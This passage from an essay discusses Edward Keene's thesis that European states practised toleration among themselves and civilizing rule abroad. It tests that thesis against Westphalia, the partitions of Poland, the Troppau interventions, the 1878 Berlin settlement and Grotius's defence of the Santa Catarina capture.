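# The dual-order thesis: toleration among European states and civilizing rule beyond Europe

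## The claim that modern international order had two purposes

The dual-order thesis holds that, from the seventeenth century onwards, European states followed one set of rules with one another and a different set with everybody else, and that the two sets served different purposes. Edward Keene, a scholar of international relations, put the thesis forward in *Beyond the Anarchical Society* (2002) and illustrated it with two nineteenth-century British officials, one a diplomat and the other in the colonial service. The diplomat could not have imagined that he had any right to govern the French. The colonial official thought it quite proper to take powers of government from an Indian prince, including powers that earlier treaties had guaranteed to the prince, if progress or the suppression of corruption seemed to require it.

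Keene calls the two purposes toleration and civilization. Toleration here means that states accept one another's independence and ways of life. Whether a ruler lets his own subjects worship as they please is a separate matter. In the nineteenth century, civilization meant commerce, technology, good government and individual rights, especially property rights. Europeans used the word to justify their rule over other peoples and to identify which peoples they could rule. Keene writes of backward and civilized peoples without quotation marks because the terms were so basic to the international law he studies, but he says he does not endorse them.

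The two purposes conflict, because a state cannot civilize its neighbour while leaving the neighbour's customs alone, as toleration requires. In Keene's account, nineteenth-century Europeans resolved this conflict geographically, by confining the civilizing to the world beyond Europe. That account leaves open whether peace among strong states protected weaker peoples, made their subjection easier, or did neither.

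### Bull's society of states

Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977), to which Keene's title alludes, is the classic statement of the view Keene attacks. Bull was a leading member of the English School, a group of international relations scholars whose central idea was the society of states. A society of states is a group of independent states that accept common rules and institutions without a government above them. Bull used "anarchical" to mean only that states have no such government, not that they live in chaos.

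In such a society, states generally recognize one another as sovereign inside their own borders and stay out of one another's internal affairs, so each has room to live as it chooses. No central authority can make or enforce law for them, so order depends on looser arrangements. The balance of power, a distribution of strength in which no party can dominate the others, protects the members' independence. Great powers sometimes take on a managing role. Law binds only the states that have consented to it. Bull's list of institutions also included diplomacy and, less obviously, war, which states could use against a member that threatened to dominate the rest.

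The usual history of this society begins with Hugo Grotius, a Dutch jurist who published his main work on the law of nations, *De Jure Belli ac Pacis*, in 1625, and with the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. Generations of scholars have treated the peace as the founding of a Europe of equal, territorially sovereign states. In his book's fourth chapter, *Two patterns of order in modern world politics*, Keene (2002) quotes Bull's view that the peace turned Grotius's idea of international society into fact. On the usual account, the society then spread as states outside Europe gained admission by meeting the "standard of civilization", the legal and political test they had to pass before Europeans would treat them as equals.

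Keene had already criticized Bull's account in *The colonising ethic and modern international society* (1998), the doctoral thesis behind the book. Keene identified three components in the account: an "absolutist" Grotius, for whom sovereignty was indivisible; a Westphalian origin; and an expansion in which Europeans imposed the standard of civilization on outsiders. Keene set out to replace all three.

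Bull's critics are sometimes unfair to him. Humphreys (2017), in *Bull's political vision*, points out that Bull treated international society as only one element of the states-system, alongside the struggle for power and the loyalties and conflicts that cross borders. Bull also placed the states-system inside a wider "world political system", and he wrote that explorers, traders, missionaries and mercenaries had helped to make that system global in the nineteenth century. He concentrated on the society of states because he judged that it mattered in 1977, when he feared it was in decline.

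Bull also questioned the story that European states formed a club and kindly opened its doors to others. An essay on the website E-IR, from the collection *System, Society and the World*, discusses *The Expansion of International Society* (1984), which Bull edited with Adam Watson. In that book, Bull called the club story the "standard European view" and found absurdities in it, such as the idea that China, Egypt and Persia became sovereign only when they joined. He and Watson reported Third World states' objection that they were regaining a place from which Europeans had wrongly excluded them. They also described the expansion of Europe and the growth of its society of states as simultaneous processes that affected each other. The essay finds nothing in their work that substantially examines Europe as a system of empires.

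Bull deserves criticism for giving empire no rules of its own, but it is unfair to say he forgot about it. He knew about the East India Company, for instance, but treated it as one of several anomalies in a world of states, even though it governed much of India until 1858.

### The states-system as an argument against Napoleon

Keene traces this way of seeing the world to the wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France. He argues that Bull's theory joins two ideas from different periods. Legal writers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries spoke of a society of nations (*societas gentium*), by which they meant a body of binding law that covered all rulers and peoples. The idea of a states-system (*Staatensystem*) came more than a century later. Conservative historians developed it in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries as a picture of European public order that would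 justify containing the Revolution and undermining Napoleon's empire. In this picture, Europe had long consisted of independent states that respected one another, so France was breaking the law when it toppled thrones and annexed its neighbours, and the coalitions against it were restoring the earlier order.

This school of history was based at the University of Göttingen, in Hanover. The historian David Armitage (2004), in *The Fifty Years’ Rift*, a review of Keene's book and two others, credits its members with coining the term "states-system". The best known of them was A. H. L. Heeren. The title of his main work, *Manual of the History of the Political System of Europe and its Colonies*, indicates the school's project, and the subtitle extends the history to the system's "Re-Establishment upon the Fall of Napoleon". Other writers on Keene's reading list were also responding to the events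 of their time. Friedrich von Gentz, for example, wrote his book on the state of Europe before and after the Revolution as a reply to a French tract of 1800.

According to Keene, later scholars wrongly start with the idea of a system of separate states and then add that these states came to form a society. The idea of the society is over a hundred years older. He thinks this mistake leads scholars to inherit a history that partisans wrote for use in a war, and to misread the lawyers of Grotius's time as thinking about a pattern of order that was mostly unknown to them.

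There are two reasons to be careful with this part of the argument. Devetak (2015), in *Historiographical Foundations of Modern International Thought*, traces histories of the states-system from Italian writers such as Leonardo Bruni and Paolo Sarpi, through the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, to Heeren. In that longer lineage, the Göttingen historians come near the end of a tradition that had served other purposes before anyone used it against Napoleon. A partisan history can also be accurate. Keene's account of the motive helps explain why the story of a Europe of equal states became popular among conservatives, but it is not evidence of how European states behaved after 1648.

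Heeren's title also helps Keene's argument because it mentions the colonies. According to the essay on E-IR, Heeren put the colonies at the heart of his history, Bull and Watson greatly admired the book, and his states-system is a forerunner of the English School's international society. The founders of the idea therefore took account of the world outside Europe, and it was their twentieth-century readers who dropped the colonies and kept only the system of states.

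### From divisible sovereignty to civilization

Keene's alternative starts from the parts of Grotius that do not fit Bull's account, particularly two propositions about rights. The first, about public authority, is that sovereignty consists of separable powers, which Grotius thought different institutions within one political community could hold. A state can therefore acquire some of the powers that originally belonged to another state and exercise them on its behalf. For example, a prince might go on taxing and judging his subjects while a foreign government conducts his diplomacy. This arrangement is divided sovereignty, and the doctrine that sovereignty can be divided in this way is called "divisible" sovereignty.

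The other proposition is that private persons also have rights in the law of nations. Under certain conditions they may appropriate unoccupied land. If no established political authority acts to protect their rights, they may defend them by "private war", meaning force that no sovereign has ordered. Keene argues that the two propositions together would suit a trading company or a band of settlers, and he finds them strikingly close to what Europeans later did overseas. Scholars who read Grotius as anticipating the Westphalian order have dismissed the passages that contain these ideas as medieval leftovers or idealistic proposals for reform.

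The ideas lasted a long time. Henry Maine, a prominent British jurist with experience of Indian government, could still write in 1864 that people had always regarded sovereignty as divisible. Works on public international law seldom mentioned individuals' property rights explicitly, but Keene does not read this as indifference. He cites Alexander Fachiri, a lawyer who wrote in 1925 that states did not need to spell out the inviolability of private property because all members of the society of states already accepted it.

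Grotius thought of the law of nations as universal, with a few exceptions, one of them a remark about the peoples of America that later became important. He meant his doctrine of divisible sovereignty to apply to authorities inside Europe as much as to any outside it. Keene does not say that Grotius divided the world in two. That division came later, during the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when Europeans began to regard equality and independence as normal among themselves and imperial paramountcy (the supreme authority of one power over rulers who keep part of their own) as normal elsewhere.

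Colonial government predated this sorting. In his fourth chapter, Keene stresses that Europeans were setting up colonial and imperial systems while the "Westphalian" system was taking shape. The order beyond Europe was therefore not a late by-product of the order within it, and it had its own political form and typical activities.

| | Among European states | Between Europeans and non-Europeans |
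|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Toleration | Civilization |
| Political form | A system of independent states | Colonial and imperial systems |
| Sovereignty | Whole, and equal from state to state | Shared out between local rulers and an outside government |
| Typical practice | Mutual recognition | Transfer of particular powers; enforcement of individuals' rights to person and property |

Keene means the right-hand column as a claim about politics and law. Other scholars had already described a capitalist world economy alongside the society of states and argued that the economy was the real basis of that society. Keene does not dispute that such an economy existed, but he objects that these critics left the conventional account of international politics unchanged and only added an economic explanation for it.

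The idea of civilization turned a difference of practice into a settled division. By the middle of the nineteenth century, lawyers used it to distinguish the family of civilized nations from the backward world outside, and officials used that distinction to decide which rules to apply. The idea also gave the rules for the outside world a purpose, which in the eyes of those who applied them was to civilize the people who lived there. The doctrine of divisible sovereignty provided the method. Europeans seldom denied a non-European ruler sovereignty altogether. They usually left him the powers they judged him competent to use and gave certain others to a European government, or to the federal government in the United States, to secure trade, property and what they considered decent administration. Armitage thinks Keene applies this pattern to too much of the colonial world.

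These two purposes gave those who judged other peoples unusual freedom. Buzan (2014), in *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*, notes that nobody ever codified the standard. In practice, Europeans measured other peoples against the forms of government then prevailing in Europe, and used the result both to control entry to international society and to justify colonialism. A ruler who wanted his powers back therefore had to meet an uncodified standard, as judged by the governments that would lose if he met it. Bull remarked that European states could not meet every part of the standard either.

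The division began to fail soon after it was complete. Keene argues that change then ran in both directions, whereas most accounts describe only new members entering the society of states. Non-European peoples slowly won recognition and respect for their differences, while Europeans began to apply the language of civilization to relations among themselves. After many wars to civilize other continents, they fought a "Great War for Civilization" mainly against each other. For Keene, the struggle against Nazism was the high point of this change. The greatest threat to civilization now came from within Europe, and it brought a version of the same racism that had once helped to separate the civilized from the uncivilized. After 1945 self-determination largely replaced the old standard of civilization, and the United Nations took on both purposes.

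Keene concludes from this history that people still want international order both to protect different ways of life and to promote a particular one, but have given up the discriminatory method used in the nineteenth century to decide which purpose applied to whom. He admits that he has no clear answer to what should replace it.

### Coexistence, common justification and cause

The thesis is easily read as claiming more than Keene argued. The phrase "toleration in Europe and civilization elsewhere" fits at least three claims of very different strength. The coexistence reading is that the two orders existed side by side. The common-justification reading is that one body of thought justified both. The causal reading is that European states' restraint towards one another brought about their rule over other peoples, or at least made it easier.

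Each reading of the claim needs different evidence. To establish coexistence, a historian has to show that Europeans of the same period applied different rules within Europe and beyond it, and treaties and administrative records are enough for this. To establish common justification, the historian needs texts showing either that the same writers derived both practices from shared premises or that later officials took their reasons from earlier theorists. Neither kind of evidence is enough for the causal reading, which requires comparing how conquest went in places or periods in which Europeans held back from fighting each other and in those in which they did not.

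Keene says his central proposition is that the modern world has long had two different patterns of political and legal order, and that the present order is an awkward and unstable mixture of them. He thinks the conventional account covers only half of this history, and his book supplies the other half. His argument that the two orders coexisted does not depend on a causal link between them.

Keene also goes some way towards showing that the two orders had a common justification, though less far than a quick reading suggests. Nineteenth-century international lawyers did justify both orders in the same books. Keene's model case is James Lorimer, whose 1883 treatise sorted the peoples of the world by their degree of civilization. But Keene finds two separate sources behind the lawyers' work. The picture of a Europe of independent states owes most to the historians who opposed Napoleon, while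 the colonial systems are closest to Grotius's theory. Keene calls this closeness an "affinity", which is a modest claim, because a practice can have an affinity with a theory that none of its practitioners has read. Armitage objects that Keene does not show colonial governments invoking Grotius at all. In his doctoral thesis, Keene described his aim as a new "ideal type" of international society, meaning a deliberately simplified model that a scholar compares with the facts. Such a model can bring out a pattern that others have missed, but it is poorly suited to showing that one part of the pattern produced another.

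Keene does not offer the causal reading, in which the European powers' restraint toward one another itself contributed to their imperialism elsewhere. Armitage comes nearer to it when he writes that the nineteenth-century conception of the states-system "facilitated, if it did not actually encourage" European imperialism, because it separated the sphere of European public law from the rest of the world. But he is describing the effect of an idea, and that idea could have eased consciences in London or Paris whether or not the European powers were in fact showing one another restraint at the time.

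Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, argues that European empires took no colonial territory from each other by conquest between 1815 and 1914, while they subjugated much of Asia and Africa. He cites a count of eighteen wars within Europe in that period and none between European empires over their colonies. By the same count, colonial competition had accounted for 14 percent of wars between European powers in the previous hundred years.

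Although restraint and conquest rise together, as one would expect on the causal reading, Goettlich's own explanation runs partly the other way. He argues that shared beliefs about civilization and free trade, the official purposes of colonial rule, helped to keep the empires at peace. If he is right, the common project of ruling others contributed to the restraint, so we cannot treat the restraint simply as what made that rule possible. His evidence also slightly complicates Keene's division between Europe and the rest of the world. The rule against conquest held better in the colonies than in Europe, where national movements gave states reasons to redraw borders by force. Colonizers therefore practiced a kind of toleration toward one another outside Europe too.

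The eighteenth century is also a problem for the causal reading. Britain won control of Bengal during a worldwide war with France, so European conquest did not require peace among Europeans. Other changes could also explain the pace of expansion in the nineteenth century. The essay on E-IR lists several that historians have proposed: steamboats that could go up African and Chinese rivers, railways where there were no rivers, quick-firing long-range guns, and better medicine. Before these, it argues, Europeans had mostly stayed at the edges of the continents and dealt with Asian states as equals or subordinates. Steamboats and quinine might have let an empire expand inland whatever its relations with its rivals.

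A weaker causal claim may still hold, that restraint among European powers helped conquest along even where it did not start it. Powers that trust each other can spare troops for distant campaigns. They can also refuse to help each other's victims, so that a local ruler who might once have sought French help against the British finds no ally. But restraint could also hinder conquest. Powers that have agreed on rules may object when one of them breaks its word to a weaker party, while rivals without an agreement may rush to annex a territory mainly to keep it from each other. Keene's general argument does not settle which effect prevailed, and the answer may well have differed from place to place.

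### Four questions for each case

Progress comes from asking the same questions of particular cases. The first is what restraint strong powers showed one another. "Peace" is too vague an answer, because two empires may avoid war while undermining each other's trade, or respect a colonial boundary while fighting over a European province. It also matters whether they held back because they accepted a rule or because they were tired, poor or busy elsewhere, since restraint that comes from exhaustion ends once they recover.

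Because sovereignty could be divided, an outside government could take some of a ruler's powers and leave him others. It might take over his foreign relations but leave his courts alone. It might demand only extraterritoriality, the exemption of its own citizens from local courts in favour of their consuls' courts. It might take the land. It is easy to forget to ask whom these powers were taken from. A prince who lost the power to tax or punish was weaker, but many of his subjects were weaker still, and colonial officials' standard defence was that they protected those subjects from him. That may sometimes have been true, but historians can't tell if they record only what happened to rulers.

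The next thing to examine is the promised improvement, which could be commerce, an end to slavery, secure property, honest courts, or some combination. It helps to know whether anyone wrote down what would count as success, who decided whether the governed had achieved it, and whether the party deciding stood to gain or lose from that success. Because the standard of civilization had no agreed criteria, the answers varied by territory, and so did the chance that outside rule would end.

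The last question is whether the restraint helped or hindered the rule. It is by far the hardest, because answering it requires knowing what the rivals would have done otherwise. Sometimes there is direct evidence. A local ruler asks a second power for support and the power declines, citing its agreement with the first; several powers agree to keep modern weapons out of a region; or a kingdom stays independent for decades because two rival neighbours each stop the other from taking it. In the first two cases, agreement among the strong worked against the weak, while in the third a weaker state benefited from their disagreement. Without such evidence, a long peace in Europe and a conquest overseas in the same years support only the coexistence reading.

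## How far European states tolerated one another

Keene keeps most of the conventional account of Europe. In the *Conclusion* of his book, he says it contains some excellent descriptions of how the European states-system works. But the political scientist Stephen Krasner argues that the Westphalian model has never accurately described many of the states to which people apply it. If he is right, the part of the conventional account that Keene kept is also flawed.

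### The Peace of Westphalia and the German princes

The Peace of Westphalia consists of two treaties of 24 October 1648, in which the Holy Roman Empire, a union of German and neighbouring territories under an elected emperor, made peace with France at Münster and with Sweden at Osnabrück. In a 2001 article on what he calls the Westphalian myth, Andreas Osiander finds in the treaties almost none of the principles that later scholars attributed to them. They contain nothing on sovereignty as a principle, non-intervention or the balance of power. Nobody had threatened the independence of France or Sweden, so they had no reason to seek confirmation of it. The Dutch won recognition from Spain in a separate treaty that January. Even the clause on Switzerland, which historians often cite as the birth of a sovereign state, came from a narrower dispute. Basel, which had joined the Swiss confederation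 after the other cantons settled their status in 1499, wanted an imperial court to stop accepting lawsuits against its citizens.

Much of both treaties concerns the Empire's internal affairs, particularly what its princes and free cities could do in their own lands. Their right to govern was called *Landeshoheit*, which English writers sometimes translate as "territorial sovereignty", though Osiander thinks this misleading. Johann Jacob Moser, an eighteenth-century authority on German constitutional law, defined Landeshoheit as the right to do whatever any ruler may do, except where limited by the laws of the Empire, agreements with subjects or the subjects' old freedoms. According to Wyduckl, in *The Imperial Constitution and Imperial Doctrine of Public Law*, France had wanted the princes to have full sovereignty, but the drafters wrote only of the free exercise of territorial rights. The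 princes could also make alliances with foreign powers, though not against the emperor, the Empire, its public peace or the treaty itself. *German History in Documents and Images*, a collection that includes the treaties in English, describes this as a new but limited right, while Osiander maintains that the princes had always had it.

The emperor governed directly only in his own family's lands, but he could veto any decision of the imperial diet, the assembly of princes and cities, and he commanded any army they raised together. He also appointed and paid the members of the Aulic Council in Vienna, one of the Empire's two supreme courts. Anyone in the Empire except the emperor's own subjects could take their ruler to one of these courts. Peasants did so often enough that in 1767 an employee of the other court, the Imperial Cameral Tribunal, complained about whole flocks of them on the road.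 The Aulic Council alone handled 2,088 cases that year.

Some rulers lost their thrones in these cases. After complaints from the local assemblies, the emperor deposed the regent of Württemberg in 1693 and the duke of Mecklenburg in 1728. If a prince defaulted on his debts, the Council could appoint a commission to govern his territory until the creditors were repaid, and put him on a pension in the meantime. It did this to the landgrave of Hesse-Darmstadt in the mid-eighteenth century. British officials in nineteenth-century India used a similar method.

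The treaties also limited a prince's power over his subjects' religion. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 had let each ruler choose the religion of his territory. Osiander explains that the negotiators at Westphalia abandoned this rule, though many books still attribute it to them. They fixed each territory's official religion as it had stood on 1 January 1624, so a prince who converted could no longer make his subjects convert too. Under the Osnabrück treaty, Catholic and Lutheran subjects who had worshipped in their own way in 1624 could continue to do so. Those who had not could worship at home, attend services in the neighbourhood and send their children to schools of their own confession abroad. Nobody could keep them out of guilds, hospitals or churchyards because of their religion.

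These guarantees covered only Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists, and the treaty barred every other religion from the Empire. A lord could still order some dissenters to emigrate, although they kept their property rights. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg began expelling some 20,000 Protestants. The Habsburgs, the most powerful princes in the Empire, largely escaped supervision because the Aulic Council could not accept cases from their lands, except those brought by Jews, who were under the emperor's special protection.

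Lawyers struggled to say who was sovereign in the Empire. The French theorist Jean Bodin had defined sovereignty as a single, absolute power, which was hard to find there. Theodor Reinkingk assigned it to the emperor, while Boguslaus Philipp von Chemnitz, under a pseudonym, assigned it to the princes and cities. Wyduckl describes a more moderate school that divided it, giving "personal" sovereignty to the emperor and "real" sovereignty to the princes and cities together. Pufendorf, whose model was a unitary state, called the Empire irregular and like a monster. Divided sovereignty, which Keene associates mainly with the colonial world, was therefore a familiar idea in central Europe.

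The Empire differed from a colony in who decided how to divide the powers. A change in imperial law required the consent of the emperor and of two of the diet's three councils, so the princes had a say in the rules that bound them. The princes and cities also nominated most of the Cameral Tribunal's judges. Osiander adds that the emperor could not use the courts to enlarge his own power at the princes' expense, because he could not remain emperor against their opposition. He therefore had reason to be fair. Johann Stephan Pütter, a jurist at Göttingen, the university of the states-system historians, praised the result in 1777. He wrote that each ruler was free to do good in his lands, but a higher power could prevent him from doing evil. Colonial governments later made much the same claim for themselves, usually without giving local rulers or their subjects comparable power over the colonial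 government.

This incomplete sovereignty benefited ordinary people. Because the prince of a small German principality was not fully independent, a peasant there could appeal to a court the prince did not control. Toleration in Keene's sense would have taken that protection away.

### Poland and the logic of equal compensation

The negotiators of 1648 also kept princes roughly level by compensating them at a third party's expense, in this case the Church's, a method that later destroyed Poland. Sweden demanded compensation for giving back the places its armies had occupied, and received half of Pomerania along with other lands. Brandenburg, which lost land as a result, received the bishoprics of Halberstadt, Minden and Cammin and the promise of the archbishopric of Magdeburg. The duke of Mecklenburg-Schwerin received two bishoprics for his own losses. The duke of Brunswick-Lüneburg had lost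 lands to these two princes, and in return his family obtained the right to alternate with a Catholic as bishop of Osnabrück.

Such bargains rested on the idea that a balance of power depends on relative strength. A state becomes weaker when its rival grows, even if it keeps all its own territory. It can go to war to prevent the rival's gain, or it can demand an equivalent gain for itself. Suppose that three powers each have a strength of 10 and a neighbour has a strength of 6. If one power takes 2 from the neighbour, it leads the others by 12 to 10, and they have a reason to fight. If all three take 2, they are level again at 12 and the neighbour has disappeared. The balance among the three survives, but it does not protect the neighbour, whose weakness makes it the easiest place to find an equivalent.

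Poland was in this position after Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire in a war that began in 1768. Austria would not accept Russian control of the Ottoman provinces on the Danube, and a war between Austria and Russia threatened to draw in Prussia, Russia's ally. Frederick II of Prussia pressed for a settlement in which Russia would reduce its demands on the Ottomans and take Polish land instead, with shares for Prussia and Austria. In August 1772 the three powers agreed to take roughly 30 percent of Poland's territory. The shares were far from equal in area. Prussia's was by far the smallest, but it joined Brandenburg to East Prussia and gave Frederick control of the lower Vistula, the route by which Poland exported its grain. Land, people, revenue and position have no common unit, so the three powers had to negotiate what counted as equal.

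Russia had already taken over part of Poland's sovereignty in 1768, when it forced the Polish parliament to grant rights to Orthodox and Protestant subjects and to accept a Russian guarantee of the constitution. That constitution let a single deputy block major legislation, and Russia used its guarantee to keep Poland weak. When Polish reformers adopted a constitution in 1791 that abolished the veto, Russia invaded. Westphalia had also made France and Sweden guarantors of the Empire's settlement, but Osiander notes that their guarantee never acquired practical importance.

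In 1793 Russia and Prussia took more Polish land. Prussia claimed its share as compensation for the cost of fighting revolutionary France. Austria received only a promise of support for its plan to exchange its Belgian provinces for Bavaria. The following year Tadeusz Kościuszko led an uprising against the partitioning powers, and in 1795 all three divided what was left. Two years later they agreed to suppress the name of Poland permanently.

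Osiander treats the end of Poland as exceptional. Apart from the city-states of northern Italy, he cannot think of a European state that disappeared before the French Revolution because it was unable to defend itself, and he links Poland's disappearance to the Revolution. He has a point, since eighteenth-century wars usually ended with adjustments to frontiers, and many German territories with almost no army survived for generations. But the Revolution cannot explain the first partition in 1772, seventeen years before it began, when Russia, Prussia and Austria took nearly a third of Poland although none of them was at war with it. Osiander also writes that Prussia refrained from attacking weaker German princes, but Frederick invaded Saxony in 1756.

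The partition of Poland in 1772 is direct evidence for the causal reading of the dual-order thesis, although it happened within Europe and the thesis places this kind of subjection outside it. Three strong states subjected a weaker one partly to avoid fighting each other, and they did avoid war. Peace was not their only motive, since Frederick had wanted the Prussian share long before the crisis. He also justified his rule there as improvement, and compared the Poles of his new province to the Iroquois. Europeans could therefore apply the language of colonization to other Europeans well before lawyers had worked out a standard of civilization.

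Compensation remained normal practice after Poland ceased to exist. When France annexed the left bank of the Rhine, the German princes who lost land there received church territories and free cities farther east. This settlement, made in 1803, eliminated many of the Empire's smaller members. At the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15, the great powers set up a statistical committee to count the inhabitants of the territories they were redistributing.

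### Intervention in Naples and Spain

After 1815 the great powers consulted one another regularly and avoided war among themselves for almost forty years. Some also claimed a right to decide how smaller states were governed. In July 1820 a revolt forced Ferdinand I, who ruled southern Italy from Naples, to accept a constitution. Austria, Prussia and Russia responded that November with the Troppau Protocol. Under it, if a revolution changed a state's government in a way that threatened other states, that state would cease to belong to the European alliance until it gave guarantees of order. The three powers undertook to bring it back, by force if necessary.

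Austrian troops occupied Naples in March 1821 and restored the king's full powers. In 1823 a French army did the same for Ferdinand VII of Spain, who had been forced to govern under a constitution since 1820. The Austrians stayed in Naples until 1827 and the French in Spain until 1828.

Both kings welcomed the foreign soldiers, which makes it hard to say whether the interventions violated toleration. Austria and France were helping fellow sovereigns if a state's independence belongs to its monarch, but they were overturning another country's choice of government if it belongs to the people. The supreme courts of the old Empire had often intervened for subjects against their rulers, whereas the Troppau powers took the rulers' side. Their good relations with one another made this easier.

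Britain rejected the Troppau doctrine. Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, accepted that Austria might act in Naples for its own security, but he denied that the alliance had a general right to police other governments. British opposition did not save the constitutions of Naples or Spain. It did more for Spain's rebellious American colonies, where Britain had trade interests and the naval power to protect them. In October 1823 the French ambassador assured Castlereagh's successor, George Canning, that France would not use force against the colonies.

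Like the later standard of civilization, the Troppau Protocol made a state's standing depend on its form of government, as judged by the powers already in the group. The resemblance is limited, because the eastern monarchies wanted to undo a political change and had no programme for developing Naples or permanently dividing its sovereignty.

### Recognition with conditions in the Balkans

The Treaty of Berlin of 1878 comes closer to the order that Keene describes outside Europe. After Russia defeated the Ottoman Empire, the great powers met in Berlin to revise the peace terms, and recognized the independence of Serbia, Romania and Montenegro. In return, these states had to accept that nobody would lose civil or political rights, public employment or access to a profession because of religion. The French delegate, William Waddington, argued that if Serbia wanted to join the European family,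 it must first accept the principles on which the other members' societies rested.

The princes of 1648 had helped negotiate the religious rules that bound them, but the Balkan governments had no vote in Berlin. The great powers did not accept the same obligation themselves. Russia signed the treaty while its laws confined most of its Jewish subjects to its western provinces.

Religion was only one part of the settlement. In Serbia, foreigners kept their consular courts until the governments concerned agreed otherwise, so extraterritoriality existed within Europe. Bulgaria received its own government but remained under the sultan's supreme authority. Austria-Hungary occupied and administered Bosnia and Herzegovina, which still formally belonged to the Ottoman Empire. Romania had to give southern Bessarabia to Russia, its ally in the war, and received formerly Ottoman northern Dobruja as compensation.

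The religious conditions did little for Romania's Jews, the largest group they were supposed to protect. Romania's constitution had restricted naturalization to Christians. In 1879 its parliament removed the restriction but required a separate act for each applicant, with an exception for several hundred Jewish war veterans. Germany, Britain and France recognized Romania the next year anyway, and most Romanian Jews remained without citizenship until after the First World War. The governments that judged whether Romania had met the condition were willing to trade it for other interests. Bismarck, the German chancellor, had used the delay in recognition to make Romania settle with German investors in its railways.

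### Whether Europe was ever a separate order

These cases are too varied and frequent to dismiss as exceptions to a general rule of toleration. Great powers compensated each other with other people's territory from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, and later did the same in Africa. More plausibly, toleration protected the great powers well and everyone else much less reliably.

Prussia's expansion supports this view. *State building, conquest and royal sovereignty in Prussia, 1815–1871* connects it to a worldwide pattern of "state-building through state destruction". The states that Prussia destroyed had full legal recognition. *Austrägalgerichtsbarkeit* (2016), a study of how members of the German Confederation settled their disputes, notes that a French diplomatic yearbook of 1859 listed Hanover among the sovereigns of Europe and gave 22 smaller German states a 19-page entry. In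 1866 Prussia annexed Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and Frankfurt. Recognition could not save them once a great power wanted their land and no other power would fight for them.

Weak states in nineteenth-century Europe were in a different position from weak states overseas. A small European state usually kept nearly all its powers of government until it lost them all at once. After Prussia annexed Hanover, Hanoverians became Prussian citizens and were soon voting in elections. Outside Europe, and in the Balkans, divided sovereignty was more common and could last for decades. This evidence supports Keene's distinction between the two kinds of order better than it supports the idea that European states left one another alone.

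Keene can also answer much of the earlier evidence, because he dates the full development of the division only to the middle of the nineteenth century. The shared sovereignty of the Holy Roman Empire, the partitions of Poland and the Troppau Protocol all came before that. If Europeans separated the two orders gradually, we would expect them to be mixed in 1648 or 1772, and German princes did move from Landeshoheit to recognized sovereignty after the Empire ended in 1806. But the dating does not answer every objection, because Keene also says the "Westphalian system" took shape alongside the early colonial systems. Given Osiander's evidence, that is a poor description of Germany before 1806.

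The settlement of 1878 is harder to explain by its date, because the division should have been clearest in that period. Keene's best answer would be that the great powers regarded the Balkan peoples as not yet fully civilized, and so applied the rules they used outside Europe. Waddington's argument and the consular courts in Serbia both fit this explanation, but it changes what "Europe" means in the thesis. Serbia's location gave it no right to equal treatment, because the great powers reserved toleration for governments they had already accepted, treated others as needing to be civilized, and decided when to accept a new one.

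## Grotius, the Dutch East Indies and North America

Keene looks for his second pattern of order mainly in the Dutch East Indies and North America. In his doctoral thesis, he traced Grotius's ideas of divisible sovereignty and appropriation through the Dutch administration of Indonesia and the westward expansion of the United States. Grotius is most closely linked to the Dutch case, because he worked for the company that conquered the islands.

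### The capture of the *Santa Catarina*

On 25 February 1603 the Dutch captain Jacob van Heemskerck attacked a Portuguese merchant ship, the *Santa Catarina*, in the Strait of Singapore, and it surrendered by nightfall. The ship and its cargo sold for more than three million guilders in Amsterdam, about £300,000 at the time. Heemskerck's employers had sent him to trade and forbidden him to use force except in self-defence or to recover losses. It was also doubtful whether anyone could have authorized the attack. The Dutch provinces were in revolt against Philip III, who ruled both Spain and Portugal, and few other governments regarded them as a sovereign state.

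Heemskerck's employers had meanwhile merged with other firms to form the Dutch East India Company, which held a monopoly of Dutch trade with Asia. In September 1604 an Amsterdam court awarded the prize to the company and the crew. The directors still wanted to win over public opinion and foreign kings, so a director's brother asked Grotius, then a lawyer of 21, for a short pamphlet, but Grotius wrote 163 folios. All but one chapter stayed in manuscript until the nineteenth century. The 2006 edition of Grotius's *Commentary on the Law of Prize and Booty*, introduced by the historian Martine van Ittersum, contains the whole work in English.

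Grotius argued that the capture was an act of public war by a sovereign Dutch state. Since few people outside the Netherlands would accept this, he added a more radical argument that did not depend on it. He held that all peoples have a natural right to trade, to sail the seas, to defend themselves and to punish those who wrong them. Courts normally take over punishment, but there are no courts on the high seas, and in some countries they are too weak to help. In such places the injured party, which can be a company of merchants, may act as its own judge. The Portuguese had never harmed Heemskerck himself, but they had intimidated Asians who wanted to trade with the Dutch, and in 1602 they had executed seventeen Dutch sailors at Macao. Grotius concluded that Heemskerck could take their ship as compensation for his employers and his country.

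Blom and Somos, in *Public-Private Concord through Divided Sovereignty* (2020), point out that Grotius meant this permission to be narrow. A private war was just only where legal remedies had failed, and a subject who fought one without the state's consent committed treason. But they also find that Grotius let a company exercise some sovereign powers under certain conditions. They suggest that he modelled this on the trade of northern Europe, where Dutch merchants had long dealt with several overlapping systems of law. If so, Grotius, who knew the Dutch Republic well but had never seen the Indies, applied a European idea to Asia.

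Grotius wrote as an advocate for the Dutch East India Company. Its directors supplied him with sworn statements about Portuguese cruelty, and he selected what helped his client. After finishing the manuscript, he drafted letters in which the directors promised Asian rulers military support and asked them to sell their spices only to the Dutch. He saw no conflict with free trade, because people who are free to trade are also free to sign an exclusive contract, and natural law then requires them to keep it. When he went to London in 1613 to defend the company's monopoly, the English quoted *The Free Sea*, the chapter he had published from the manuscript, against him.

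### Sovereign powers and unequal alliances

Grotius set out his general theory of divided sovereignty in *De Jure Belli ac Pacis*. Sovereignty is in itself a single thing, he says, but people sometimes divide it. They may divide it by territory, as when one emperor ruled the eastern half of the Roman Empire and another the western, or by function, as when a people chooses a king but keeps certain powers for itself. A king shares his sovereignty if the people hold some power outright or have the right to compel him, but not if he merely promises to respect the laws.

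Critics said that a state divided in this way would be a body with two heads. Grotius replied that every form of government has its inconveniences, and that a lawyer should determine who holds a right by asking what the people who granted it intended, regardless of which arrangement the lawyer would prefer. This reply made his theory easy to use overseas, because it turned questions about good government into questions about what a treaty contained.

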